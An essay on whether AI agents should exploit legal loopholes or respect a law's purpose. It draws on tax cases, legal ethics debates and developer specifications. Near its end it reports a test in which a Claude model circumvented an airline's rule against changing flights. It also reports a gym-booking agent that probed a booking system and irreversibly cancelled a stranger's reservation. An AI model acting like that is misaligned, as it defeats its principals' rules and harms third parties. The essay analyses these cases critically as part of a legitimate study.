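AI agents strengthen the case for rules when they turn a rare scheme into a common one. If ten million households copy a single scheme, the legislature can ban it by name, or a court can strike it down once and let the precedent settle the other cases. But agents could also produce many different schemes. If 10,000 schemes had 50 users each, none would reach the 91 cases needed to justify its own rule, and writing 10,000 rules would cost $10 billion before anyone applied them. Applying a single standard to all 500,000 users would cost about $5 billion, which is half as much but still far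 too much for courts to handle.

The standard is affordable only if most cases stay out of court. If law-abiding agents rejected the cases that clearly fail the standard and left one case in a hundred for judges, the cost would fall to about $50 million. Tax authorities could also use AI to apply the standard more cheaply, which, on Kaplow's analysis, would strengthen the case for standards.

David Weisbach, a tax scholar at the University of Chicago, explains in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) why tax differs from many other fields. Drafters can normally ignore rare cases because getting a few wrong does little damage. But taxpayers choose their transactions, so if a rule treats a rare transaction too generously, advisers will find it and make it common. With rules alone, drafters have to cover every rare case in advance, and the rules grow more complex with each attempt. A broad standard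 added to simpler rules can deal with the rare cases and leave ordinary taxpayers with rules they can follow.

Weisbach's argument is stronger if agents are good at finding unusual transactions, because the drafter can then ignore even fewer of them. Congress reasoned similarly in a 2010 committee report, quoted by the Tenth Circuit, which concluded that no purely rule-based tax system can prescribe the right outcome for every conceivable transaction.

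### Why standards harden into rules

Standards may lose this advantage over time. In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), McBarnet and the legal scholar Christopher Whelan argued that when broad principles and economic substance are used to control creative compliance, there is pressure to turn them back into detailed rules. Businesses want to know what the law allows, officials want to treat similar cases alike, and courts have to give reasons. Each ruling, example and piece of guidance makes the standard more definite, and advisers can then design the next scheme around it.

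British firms had kept debts out of their accounts by placing them in companies that they controlled but did not legally own. Parliament then added a broader test in 1989, based on whether one company actually exercised a "dominant influence" over another. Directors who are unsure whether a joint venture meets that test will ask for guidance. Guidance that names particular voting rights or vetoes helps honest directors, but it also shows dishonest directors which ones to avoid.

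Agents could speed this up. They could read each ruling on the day it appeared, compare it with every earlier one and adjust a tax scheme until it resembled the cases taxpayers had won. They could also add a minor business purpose and write the documents to support it. American law already limits part of this, because a hope of profit helps the taxpayer only if the expected profit before tax is substantial compared with the tax benefit.

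Courts can also refuse to let a standard harden into rules. Liberty Global argued that its plan was exempt because some of its steps were "basic business transactions", such as forming a company. The Tenth Circuit judged the plan as a whole and predicted that if such steps could exempt a plan, advisers would add them to their schemes as protection. Judges have applied *Gregory* for more than ninety years, so McBarnet and Whelan's process does not inevitably make a standard useless. But keeping a standard open in this way gives taxpayers less certainty.

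### The cost of uncertainty

Legal philosophers broadly agree that law should be clear enough to guide people. Prebble and Prebble accept that general anti-avoidance rules breach this principle. Hart called the doubtful fringe of a law its penumbra, and they suggest that such rules are arguably "nothing but penumbras", because legislatures adopt them to catch schemes that nobody can describe in advance.

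Critics compare broad standards with some alarming laws. In 1935 the Nazi-controlled Senate of Danzig made it a crime to do anything that deserved punishment according to "sound popular feeling". China's Qing dynasty had an offence of doing what ought not to be done. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people whose rights are unclear do not know the limits of their freedom. On this view, a vague tax rule is objectionable even if officials apply it wisely, because citizens depend on the officials' judgement.

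Tax professionals often also complain that fear of such rules stops sensible business deals. Prebble and Prebble found little support for this. In every case they knew of, an informed bystander would have expected the scheme to count as avoidance. One of them also repeatedly asked at professional meetings for examples of legitimate deals that taxpayers had abandoned out of fear, and received none. This evidence is informal, and abandoned deals do not produce court cases. But tax advisers have good reason to remember such examples, so their failure to offer any suggests that such deals are rare.

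Because a broad standard is uncertain, its effect can also depend on the judges who apply it. In Australia, Chief Justice Garfield Barwick believed that Parliament had to specify tax obligations clearly, and under him the High Court rarely applied the general anti-avoidance rule. In a 1977 case, a university student named Cridland had bought an interest in a farming trust that entitled him to one dollar a year. This made him a "primary producer", who could average his income over several years under a relief meant for farmers. The court allowed him to use this relief to spread part of his later salary back over his years as a student, when he earned little.

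An AI agent could offer a scheme like Cridland's to every student in a country. Parliament replaced the Australian rule with a more detailed one in 1981, but the old rule's wording had not been the main problem, since the High Court was able to revive that rule after Barwick retired.

Anti-avoidance law is also slow. Gregory sold her shares in 1928 and lost in the Supreme Court in 1935. Liberty Global carried out its plan in 2018 and lost its appeal in 2026. A decision can recover the tax retroactively, but taxpayers who are not sure of losing may use a scheme for years in the meantime. Penalties are harder to justify in such cases because the taxpayers could not have known for certain that they were wrong, but the American penalty still applies. Bloomberg Law's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (May 2026) reported that the owner of a metal coating business had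 to pay 40% on top of his unpaid tax in a case that followed *Patel*.

### Rules outside tax

Most regulation outside tax has no general doctrine like the one in *Gregory*. The Basel capital rules of 1988, for instance, had no general anti-avoidance rule to cancel the benefit of moving loans off a bank's books. People facing prison have a stronger claim to clear warning than people facing a tax bill, and American courts have traditionally read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. This makes it harder to punish someone for defeating a rule's purpose while obeying its words.

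Some civil law countries, however, forbid using legal rights for improper purposes, under a doctrine known as abuse of rights. European Union law has a similar principle, which courts have applied well beyond tax. A German company exported potato starch to Switzerland, claimed a European export subsidy and then brought the starch straight back. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), the European Court of Justice held that a company can lose such a subsidy if it has met the formal conditions artificially and defeated the purpose of the rules. Lawmakers could therefore extend anti-avoidance rules to other fields if they were willing to accept the uncertainty.

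However, the remedy would often be weaker there, because a court can recover a tax or a subsidy years later but cannot undo the pollution a factory released in the meantime.

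## The view that an agent may rightly use every lawful gap for its user

One of the best-known defences of tax planning comes from Judge Learned Hand's appeals court opinion in Evelyn Gregory's case, which later reached the Supreme Court. In *Helvering v. Gregory*, Hand (1934) held that people may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes as low as possible, and that "there is not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes". Defenders of loopholes like to quote this line, but Hand ruled against Gregory.

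Hand agreed with the Board of Tax Appeals that wanting to avoid tax does not disqualify anyone from a relief. The Board had reasoned that such a detailed statute left little room for inferences about what Congress meant. Hand replied that even the words of a detailed statute must be read in their setting, because a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". He accepted that Averill was a real company and that the transfers took place, but he found no reorganization, for much the same reason as the Supreme Court did in 1935. Gregory was entitled to pay no more tax than the law required, but without a reorganization she owed more than she had paid.

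The British counterpart is the House of Lords' *Commissioners of Inland Revenue v Duke of Westminster* (decided in 1935 and usually cited as 1936). The duke owed surtax, an extra tax on high incomes. He could deduct annual payments promised by deed, but not his servants' wages. His gardener, Frank Allman, earned 60 shillings a week. In 1930 the duke signed a deed promising Allman 38 shillings a week for up to seven years in recognition of his past service. Allman kept working and still received 60 shillings, but only 22 of them now counted as wages. The deed allowed him to claim his full wages as well, for a total of 98 shillings, but Stevens (2013) explains that the staff were expected not to.

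The duke won in the House of Lords. Lord Tomlin said that "Every man is entitled if he can to order his affairs" to reduce his tax, and that if he succeeds, he need not pay more, "however unappreciative the Commissioners of Inland Revenue or his fellow taxpayers may be". He also rejected the idea that judges should tax the "substance" of an arrangement instead of the legal rights it creates. Lord Atkin dissented because he thought the payments were really wages, but he too accepted that everyone, "whether poor and humble or wealthy and noble", may arrange their income to attract the least tax.

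Hand and Atkin therefore both accepted the taxpayer's right to pay no more than the law demands, but both would have made the taxpayer pay. That right does not settle how much the law demands. British courts now read tax statutes more broadly than Tomlin did, and Stevens describes the Westminster principle as "no longer sacrosanct". A defender of loyal agents can accept all this, but the user is then entitled only to gaps that survive the courts' doctrines, as Bowater's did.

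### Pepper's defence of the amoral lawyer

Stephen Pepper, a law professor at the University of Denver, offered a moral argument for advisers who help with anything lawful. Pepper (1986), in *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role*, defends the usual view that lawyers should serve their clients' lawful aims without judging them. He calls this role amoral, but he argues that it is a morally good role to fill, because it serves individual autonomy, equality and diversity. The argument runs roughly as follows:

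1. Law gives people tools for running their own lives, such as contracts, wills and companies.
2. In a complicated legal system, people often need a lawyer to use these tools.
3. Someone whose lawyer holds back lawful options has less access to the law than other people, and so is not a "first-class" citizen.
4. Lawyers have different moral views, so a client's options would depend on which lawyer they happened to hire.

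Pepper feared that if lawyers did filter the law in this way, there would be an "oligarchy of lawyers", in which unelected advisers decided what people could do in practice. *The Role of Attorney Conscience*, a short defence of the amoral role, adds that the role has a practical advantage, because lawyers can improve their legal skills without also having to study how anyone knows what is right.

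Pepper (1995), in *Counseling at the Limits of the Law*, adds that law must be public to guide anyone, and that much of it reaches the people it governs through lawyers. He admits that clients can use this knowledge either to follow the law or to avoid it. If people learn that the police rarely patrol a road with a 55 mph limit, some will drive at 55 and others at 63.

Pepper also saw a serious problem with making the law the only limit on what a lawyer does, because many American lawyers think of law partly as a prediction of what officials will do. In one example, a regulation bans waste water containing more than 0.050 grams of ammonia per litre, but a factory's lawyer knows that officials ignore anything up to 0.075 grams. A client who learns this may treat the higher figure as the real limit and release 50% more ammonia than the regulation allows, without using any gap in its wording.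 An agent told to stay within the law would need to know which figure counts. Pepper's preferred remedy is "moral dialogue", in which the lawyer gives the advice but also discusses with the client whether acting on it would be right.

### Luban's reply and Pepper's answer

The philosopher David Luban replied to Pepper's original article in the same journal with *The Lysistratian Prerogative* (1986). The title refers to a Greek comedy in which women refuse to sleep with their husbands until the men end a war. Luban thinks lawyers may likewise withhold their services from a client whose plans are wrong.

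Luban accepts that people's freedom to choose is valuable, but denies that this makes it good to help them with whatever they choose. He also points out that something can benefit a society and still be immoral, as when Spain grew rich by plundering the Inca Empire. A lawyer does not rule a client by refusing to help. People often drop a scheme, sometimes before seriously considering it, because they know others would not go along with it. Luban regards such informal obstacles, including a lawyer's refusal, as a normal part of living with other people.

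Luban also objects that only some people can afford Pepper's first-class citizenship. He argues that nobody should have it unless everyone does, as long as those without it still have basic rights and a decent minimum.

Pepper's *A Rejoinder to Professors Kaufman and Luban* (1986) argues that Luban undervalues freedom. As Pepper reads him, Luban thinks the law leaves many moral choices to individuals mainly because wrong choices are hard to define and police. Pepper thinks freedom is itself a reason to leave people these choices. He imagines a client who asks a lawyer about the law on euthanasia. A jury might refuse to convict in such a case, and Pepper asks why the client's chance of learning this should depend on the lawyer's view of euthanasia. He calls Luban's alternative "hit-or-miss moral screening" and thinks full advice combined with moral dialogue is better.

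Pepper has the stronger case where lawmakers deliberately left a choice to the individual, such as whether to leave money to an ungrateful son. But lawmakers usually do not intend to leave loopholes. Bankers could take untaxed pay in wine because Parliament failed to foresee it, not because Parliament decided to allow it, and this fits Luban's explanation much better. Pepper could still reply that somebody has to decide whether a gap was deliberate, and that a private adviser has no special authority to do so. This reply is strongest where informed people sincerely disagree about a rule's purpose, as they did over the Vesteys' taxes.

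The appeal to autonomy is also weaker when the client is a company, because only its managers and owners have lives to lead. The company's freedom to move debts off its books has little to do with human dignity.

Pepper and Luban wrote about human lawyers, who can refuse a client even if they seldom do. A purely loyal agent would never refuse a lawful request, so its users would not face the informal obstacle that Luban describes.

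### Would equal access make loopholes fairer?

Cheap agents would weaken Luban's objection about cost. Rich people already pay advisers to find loopholes, so an agent that refused to do the same for an ordinary household would preserve their advantage. This argument is strong from the household's point of view, because a household that declines to use a loophole that richer people use pays its full tax and also helps make up for the tax they avoid.

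But equal access to advice does not bring equal benefits, because a loophole is usually worth more to someone with more money at stake. Suppose 99 ordinary households each have $4,000 of investment income and one rich household has $4 million. The tax rate is 20%, and a loophole exempts half of this income, so using it saves an ordinary household $400 and the rich one $400,000. At first only the rich household can afford the advice needed to use the loophole. The government recovers the lost $400,000 by charging all 100 households $4,000 each.

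Then every ordinary household gets a $5 agent and uses the loophole too. The government loses another $39,600 and raises the charge by $396. Each ordinary household has now saved $400, spent $5 and paid an extra $396, so it is $1 worse off than before. If the government had closed the loophole instead, each would have been $4,000 better off.

This result depends on the equal charge. If the government recovered the money mainly from the rich, ordinary households would come out ahead. Still, the example shows that a household can fairly complain about being the only one to pay in full, even though households as a group gain little or nothing when everyone uses the loophole. The case for equal access is much stronger for reliefs that lawmakers meant people to have. An agent that finds a deduction or benefit its user had never heard of helps the user without defeating any rule's purpose.

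### Using a loophole until lawmakers close it

Defenders of loyal agents can also argue that widespread use of loopholes helps repair the law. Officials may overlook a loophole that a hundred rich families use quietly, but they will notice one that appears on ten million tax returns. Lawmakers can then close it or decide to leave it open. Open use may also produce test cases that clarify the law. Wendel, a legal ethicist at Cornell, reports a related argument that lawyers should be spared moral criticism because they need room for creative advocacy.

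The argument is strongest when many people use the same loophole, the harm is reversible and officials can see what is happening. It is weaker when agents devise a different scheme for every few users, because no single scheme stands out. The argument also gives people a reason to use loopholes openly, for example by attaching an explanation to a tax return. A purely loyal agent would do this only if the law required it or the user benefited, because an explanation invites scrutiny. If the loophole is in a pollution rule, the neighbours bear the harm while lawmakers decide whether to close it.

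### Power that nobody voted for

An assistant that withholds lawful options has some control over what its user can do. Pepper's worry about an oligarchy applies more strongly to a few companies whose models advise millions of people than to a profession with many independent members. Kruse (2005), in *Lawyers, Justice and the Challenge of Moral Pluralism*, considers the fear that unpopular clients would find no help if lawyers could refuse on moral grounds. She answers that lawyers' moral views differ, so they would not all refuse the same client. But copies of one AI model could all refuse the same request, leaving users without help if they could not turn to a different model.

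Simon (2015) observes that fear of an oppressive state shaped the work of Pepper and other classic writers on lawyers' ethics. With AI assistants, the power to filter people's access to the law would belong to private companies, which citizens cannot vote out.

This is a good reason for companies to be open about what their assistants refuse to do, but a weaker one for assistants to use every gap, because a company also chooses that policy. If a developer builds an agent that gives no weight to a factory's neighbours, the neighbours live with the results, although they never voted for the developer or agreed to its terms.

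An agent can also decline to carry out an option without hiding it. It could tell its user that a loophole exists and explain the harm it does, but refuse to set up the companies and file the forms. The user would still learn what the law is, which is most of what Pepper's argument from publicity requires. This approach would not fully satisfy his argument about access, since few households could carry out a complicated scheme alone.

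### What loyalty means in agency law

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control. Riedl and Desai explain in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that the agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. If you send an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and the agent finds them for $9,000, the agent may not charge you $10,000 and keep the difference. This duty of loyalty is mainly meant to prevent such self-dealing, and it does not entitle the principal to every advantage at other people's expense.

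An agent's authority covers explicit instructions and whatever the agent reasonably understands to be necessary for the task. An agent told to send a document overnight can choose the courier. By this test, a user who asks an agent to "do my taxes" has probably authorised the usual deductions. The request much less clearly covers setting up a company and a pair of artificial loans, so a careful agent would ask first.

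Agency law also protects outsiders. Riedl and Desai stress that a principal's authority never overrides the law. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on AI and agency law, adds that human agents are personally liable for their own fraud or negligence, even when they act within their authority. But this liability does little to discourage creative compliance, because the harm it does to others is usually not a legal wrong.

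### Circular 230 and the reasonable basis standard

American tax advisers face stricter limits. Circular 230, a set of Treasury regulations, bars lawyers, accountants and others who represent taxpayers before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from knowingly or recklessly advising a client to take a position on a tax return that lacks a "reasonable basis". The position needs reasonable support from legal authorities such as statutes, regulations or court decisions, and being merely arguable is not enough. Tax lawyers often put this standard at roughly a 20% chance of success, although the regulations give no percentage. If the return does not disclose the position, the adviser generally needs "substantial authority", often put at about 40%.

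Circular 230 also forbids practitioners to take into account, when giving written advice, the chance that the IRS will not audit the return. Pepper's 1995 article describes a client with an arguable tax position that would probably lose in court, and a lawyer who knows that the IRS audits fewer than 2% of such returns. Pepper asks whether the lawyer should tell the client the audit rate, since the client is then likely to take the position.

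Suppose the position would save a household $800 and has a 20% chance of success in court. With a 2% chance of an audit, the household has a 1.6% chance of having to pay the $800, an expected cost of $12.80. It might owe no penalty, since a reasonable basis normally protects a taxpayer from the penalty for negligence, unless a stricter rule such as the economic substance penalty applies. Taking a position that is probably wrong therefore leaves the household about $782 ahead on average, after the $5 it pays for an agent.

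The household might make the same decision even if it ignored the odds of an audit. If the IRS were certain to challenge the position, a 20% chance of saving $800 would still be worth $160. That is too little to justify a $2,000 adviser, but enough to justify a $5 agent and $100 of hassle. The reasonable basis standard therefore allows many weak claims that high fees have kept people from making. A loyal agent could file them, so using "every lawful gap" would in practice include making many claims that a court would probably reject.

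### Which of these limits reach an AI agent

*Agents Aren't Agents* argues that an AI system cannot be an agent in the legal sense, because it cannot make agreements, own property or lose a licence. The company that provides the system is a more plausible agent, but it may use its terms of service to limit its duties and the user's remedies. The paper also argues that AI agents probably cannot be purely loyal, since developers, hosts and providers all give them instructions that may conflict with the user's.

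Some of these instructions protect other people, but others may serve the provider. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds the same item at $425 and $450 and buys it at the higher price because its provider has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. This should also worry anyone who relies on an assistant to find every lawful saving, because the assistant may have been built to overlook some.

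In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue against applying agency law directly to software, which does not respond to penalties as people do. They treat the law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for engineering methods to do both. For example, the interfaces through which an agent uses other companies' services can restrict what it can do, and developers can train it to avoid conflicts of interest. They find that computer science currently lacks the duty of loyalty and propose adding it to alignment training.

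Circular 230 has a similar gap. It binds a tax lawyer who uses an AI agent, but not a household that uses one to prepare its own return. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the IRS could not use its power over practitioners to regulate people who only prepare returns for pay. Those preparers still face separate penalties for unreasonable positions, and a company that sells an AI agent might face them too if it counts as a preparer. The reasonable basis standard still matters to the household because it affects the penalties the household may owe.

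Developers could extend Desai and Riedl's approach to tax by training agents to reject positions without a reasonable basis and to ignore the odds of an audit. If they added only the duty of loyalty, a household could get an adviser that recommends positions a human tax lawyer could not.

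## The view that an agent should respect the purpose of the law

A developer could also build an agent that declines to defeat a law's purpose, even where the wording and the courts would let its user do so. The arguments for this restraint come mostly from writing about lawyers and tax advisers.

In *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law* (2010), W. Bradley Wendel argues that lawyers should protect their clients' legal entitlements, which are often narrower than their interests. People disagree about what is fair but have to live under common rules. Democratic lawmaking lets them settle these disputes for practical purposes, through a procedure that gives everyone some say. A lawyer who twists a statute to suit a client releases that client from the settlement while everyone else stays bound by it. Wendel therefore wants lawyers to read the law to find out what it requires. One of his main examples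 is advice from US Justice Department lawyers in 2002, which defined torture so narrowly that the definition excluded very brutal interrogations.

Wendel wants lawyers to defer to an honest reading of the law, not to their own consciences, as Luban does. This position partly answers Pepper's fear of rule by unelected advisers, because an agent that respected a statute's purpose would, at least in principle, be applying the legislature's judgement rather than its developer's.

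Tax is a good test of this idea because few tax rules have moral content of their own. Hurting someone would be wrong even if the law allowed it, but deducting an expense in one year instead of spreading it over five is not inherently right or wrong. If taxpayers have a moral duty to follow such rules, it is because the law is reasonably just and other people are obeying it. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates gave similar reasons for refusing to escape from prison, arguing that he had benefited from Athens and that a city could not survive if its citizens ignored its laws. On this view, taxpayers need pay no more than the law requires, as Hand held, but they have to work out honestly what it requires, using its purpose, earlier rulings and anti-avoidance doctrines as well as its words.

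Advisers have a further reason to read the law fairly. The American Bar Association's model rules distinguish between arguing a client's case and advising a client what to do. In court, a one-sided reading does little damage, because another lawyer argues the opposite and a judge decides. Nobody corrects an adviser's reading before a tax return is filed, and usually nobody does afterwards. The adviser should therefore ask who ought to win a dispute over the scheme, as well as who would win it. An agent that prepares a household's tax return is in the same position as an adviser.

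A Louisiana case shows the difference. Lane Thomas, a Louisiana resident, set up a Montana company by mail and had it buy a $350,000 motorhome from a Louisiana dealer. He took the vehicle home but registered it in Montana, where neither he nor the vehicle had ever been. Louisiana collects sales tax on vehicles at registration and Montana has no sales tax, so he saved about $35,000. In *Thomas v. Bridges* (2014), the Louisiana Supreme Court ruled for him, partly because the tax authority had pursued Thomas and not the company that owned the vehicle. The authority had also waited too long to argue that the company was a sham.

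A purely loyal agent could cite this ruling and offer the scheme to every buyer of an expensive car in Louisiana. A fair-minded adviser would notice that the state taxes both vehicles sold there and vehicles bought elsewhere and used there, and would conclude that legislators did not mean to exempt a vehicle both sold and used in the state. The scheme was also riskier than Thomas's victory suggests, since Colorado won more than a dozen criminal convictions over similar schemes.

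McBarnet studied what happened to broad anti-avoidance laws and came to a related conclusion, that they do not change the attitude of people who treat the law as raw material to work on for a client's benefit. After the judges in *Ramsay* remarked that the scheme was "all over by lunch" and had no business purpose, advisers spread later schemes over a longer period, added a business purpose and recorded it in the minutes. After Parliament adopted the "dominant influence" test for subsidiaries, firms set up 50-50 joint ventures and claimed that neither partner had such influence.

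Officials were also reluctant to use their new powers. The panel that enforced British accounting rules could reject accounts that followed the rules literally but did not give a "true and fair view", but by 2001 it had never used this power to stop creative compliance. McBarnet therefore called for a culture in which people judge compliance by a law's policy as well as its words, though she conceded that this was "problematic in many ways".

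Changing the attitudes of a whole profession would take a long time. But developers choose how an agent treats the law, and one decision affects all its users. This is probably the best reason to think that restraint could work better in AI agents than it has in people.

### The Law-Following AI proposal

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues present the most detailed plan for building respect for law into agents. They want the law to impose duties directly on agents, without necessarily giving them rights, and to require developers to design agents that obey it. A law-following agent would refuse to break the law for its user even if nobody would find out.

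*Law-Following AI* (2025) contrasts a law-following agent with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would harm its user too much. A henchman is like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police. It resembles the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only as a way to predict what will happen to him. A law-following agent would behave more like a person who accepts legal rules as obligations, an attitude Hart called the internal point of view.

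The proposal gives priority to the core of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. It does not require agents to obey every law perfectly. They could take some legal risk, because it is often unclear what the law requires. Agents that exercise government power might have to pass a test before deployment. O'Keefe and his co-authors are unsure when such a requirement would be justified for other agents.

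None of this would stop a purely loyal agent from using loopholes, since such an agent already refuses to break the law. The proposal mostly leaves the relation between the law's letter and its purpose to future research. One open question is how to tell whether an agent is trying in good faith to follow a reasonable reading of the law or merely rationalizing. For example, the agent might predict what a court would decide, but it should not factor in its chances of bribing the judge or hiding the evidence.

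Making agents obey the law could increase creative compliance unless developers also give them some reason to respect the law's purpose, though this is still an open question. An agent that cannot use illegal means has a strong incentive to find legal ones, including gaps that lawmakers would have closed if they had known about them.

The proposal's main argument for following law instead of a developer's own values is that statutes are a more legitimate guide than a company's ethics, because elected representatives had to agree on them. This argument could also support respecting a law's purpose. If the legitimacy of statutes gives an agent a reason to comply with a tax on smoke, it seems to give the agent a reason not to make the tax useless.

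A critic could reply that the representatives agreed only on the words. People who vote for the same bill often want different things from it, and the bill may need an exemption to win a majority. An agent that respects purpose would have to respect these bargains too. An owner who made £40,000 on a plot of land, below the threshold for Britain's development land tax, had no reason to feel guilty. Bowater's case was different because nothing suggests that anyone in Parliament had bargained for the right to divide one sale into five.

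### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its model Claude to act. Anthropic observes that human conscience and professional culture act as a backstop where the letter of the law would permit something morally catastrophic, and it wants Claude to provide a similar backstop. Claude should also avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when a user asks for them. When an operator, a business that builds a product on Claude, is in conflict with the product's users, Claude should normally side with the operator, but not if this would cause significant harm to third parties.

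OpenAI gives its models a narrower role. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists preventing serious harm to users or others as one of three goals behind the company's rules. But OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command, from the company's rules to developers' instructions to users' requests, and not to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. A version of the rules quoted in *Law-Following AI* also requires models to comply with applicable laws.

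Both companies therefore reject the idea that anything lawful is acceptable, but they mostly want their agents to refuse only when the harm is serious. A single case of creative compliance often does too little harm to qualify. A household that avoids $800 in tax does no one serious harm, but ten million such households would cost the government $8 billion. To prevent this, a developer would have to make the agent consider what would happen if every copy of it gave the same advice.

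### Four answers to the same request

Suppose a factory owner asks an agent to carry out the rearrangement that takes the factory's smoke outside the wording of a tax. As before, the smoke does £100 of damage to the neighbours, filters cost £60 and the rearrangement costs £10, but these amounts are now yearly. The agent could help fully, help after explaining the harm, help only if the owner agrees to disclose the arrangement to the authority, or decline and say so.

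The results depend on how people respond. Suppose that one owner in five drops the plan after a warning, and that an owner whose agent declines installs filters. If nobody discloses the arrangement, officials take ten years to discover it and close the gap. If someone does, they take two, after which the factory installs filters. Over ten years, the average costs for each factory are:

| What the agent does | Cost to the factory | Harm to the neighbours | Total |
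|---|---|---|---|
| Helps fully | £100 | £1,000 | £1,100 |
| Warns, then helps | £200 | £800 | £1,000 |
| Helps only with disclosure | £500 | £200 | £700 |
| Declines | £600 | £0 | £600 |

A warning respects the owner's freedom, and Pepper's "moral dialogue" is similar to a warning. But a warning would have to change the minds of four in five owners to do as well as disclosure does here. Users also tire of frequent warnings. Anthropic tells Claude to avoid unnecessary caveats and not to moralize at people who have not asked for ethical guidance, so an agent following this advice would have to save its warnings for schemes that do real damage.

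When the purpose of a rule is in doubt, disclosing the loophole to the authorities is attractive because it keeps the user's option open for a time and gives lawmakers a chance to decide what they meant. But it only works if the authorities read what people send them, and if they take ten years to act, the neighbours are no better off than if the agent had simply helped. The agent should also get the owner's consent first, because users would not trust an assistant with even ordinary questions if it reported them without telling them.

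Of the options in the table, declining protects the neighbours best, but it is worst for the owner and does the most damage when the agent is wrong about the law. An agent that declines should do so openly. Anthropic wants Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector", which may keep its reasons to itself but must not quietly do a worse job while implying that it has done its best. A tax agent that noticed a loophole and pretended not to would violate this standard and leave the user no chance to disagree or ask someone else.

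A sensible agent would probably respond differently depending on the case. It might help freely with choices that legislators intended, ask for disclosure where informed people disagree, and decline where a scheme plainly defeats a rule that protects other people. To do this, it would need to be able to tell these cases apart.

### Telling a loophole from a legitimate choice

A rule banning vehicles from a park covers an ambulance by its words but probably not by its purpose. Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, gave people in 15 countries short cases in which wording and purpose conflicted, and asked whether someone had broken the rule. People tended to go by the wording, which suggests that respecting a law's purpose is not just a matter of common sense. The strength of this tendency varied a lot between countries, and legal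 experts went by the wording more than other people did.

In another of their experiments, pairs of players had an incentive to give the same answer but could not talk to each other. This made them favour the literal meaning more. The studies, which had 5,794 participants in all, suggest that people rely on wording partly because it is easier to agree on than purpose. That is a good reason for courts to take the text seriously, but it doesn't show that people approve of exploiting the text. Someone can think that Bowater broke no rule and still disapprove of what it did.

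In *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior in Humans and Large Language Models*, Murthy and colleagues (2023) compared people with language models on everyday situations in which someone obeys an instruction, refuses it or finds a loophole. For example, a child told to put the tablet down lays it on the table and keeps watching. Like people, many of the models predicted that a loophole would cause less trouble than an open refusal, so even models that are now several generations old could often distinguish the two.

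Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated eight experiments on moral and legal judgement with four language models, including GPT-4. The models' answers varied less than people's did and often exaggerated the patterns found in people. If one model advises millions of users, its copies may all make the same mistake about a doubtful tax scheme on which a thousand tax officials would give a range of opinions.

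A test of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 came closer to the work of an agent. In τ2-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, the model plays an airline employee who must follow the company's policies. The policy barred changes to flights booked on basic economy tickets, and the test's designers expected the model to refuse such requests. Anthropic reports in the model's system card, a document on its abilities and safety, that Claude found two ways round the ban. One was to cancel the booking and make a new one, on the reasoning that this was not a "modification". The other used a provision that let any passenger change cabin:

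1. Upgrade the passenger from basic economy to a higher class, for which the passenger pays the difference.
2. Change the flights, as the policy allows for tickets in that class.
3. If the passenger wishes, downgrade the ticket again.

Nobody had told Claude to look for loopholes. It seems to have been trying to help customers in difficulty. When one simulated passenger needed new flights after a death in the family, Claude's written reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking". Claude scored 70.1% on the original airline tasks and 87.8% on a corrected version that dealt with these loopholes. The corrections also fixed other errors, so the difference in scores does not measure how often Claude used the loopholes.

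Anthropic assessed this behaviour rather differently in two documents. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model's release announcement, called the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)", but added that similar cleverness elsewhere could count as reward hacking. The system card described a gap between following the letter and the spirit of instructions, and advised businesses to write policies precisely enough to close loopholes.

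If the passenger upgrades and keeps the better ticket, the airline receives the price it charges for flexibility. This does not seem to defeat the rule's purpose, unless the airline wanted to prevent basic economy passengers from changing flights even if they paid more. If the passenger upgrades, changes the flight and immediately downgrades, the upgrade serves only to get around the rule, as Evelyn Gregory's six-day company did. An agent that respects the rule's purpose could therefore offer the first option and refuse the second, or ask the airline which it meant to allow.

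Anthropic also found that the behaviour stopped when the policy said it was meant to prevent modifications by any route. This is encouraging, because it suggests that a model can respect a purpose once it is stated. But statutes are harder to amend than an airline's policy, and many do not state their purposes, so an agent would often have to infer the purpose from official reports, court rulings and the rest of the statute.

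Claude was working for the airline and was supposed to apply its rules, but the loopholes helped the customer at the airline's expense. Claude was therefore not serving its own principal too eagerly. Concern for the customer was enough to make it look for a way around a rule.

The gym booking that Schneier and Raghavan describe in *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) began in a similar way but probably ended in a breach of the law. A man named Andrew asked an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for AI assistants, to book gym classes for him. Within minutes, the agent found a way to book several weeks ahead, far beyond the intended limit. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent tested whether the booking system would let it cancel someone else's reservation, and the test removed the person who was first in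 line.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes this as the first known autonomous AI hack in Australia. The agent could not undo the hack. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that it told Andrew, "Bad news – I can’t add them back". ASD (2026), the Australian government's cybersecurity agency, classed the incident as specification gaming, which is much the same as reward hacking.

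Claude used options that the airline's written policy gave to every passenger, whereas the gym agent did things that the software failed to prevent, which is not the same as having permission. Nobody had authorised it to cancel a stranger's place, and changing other people's data without authority can be a crime in Australia. An agent that reliably obeyed the law should have stopped before the cancellation. An agent that respected the purpose of rules would have stopped earlier, when it found that it could book beyond the limit, which presumably existed to give other members a fair chance of a place.

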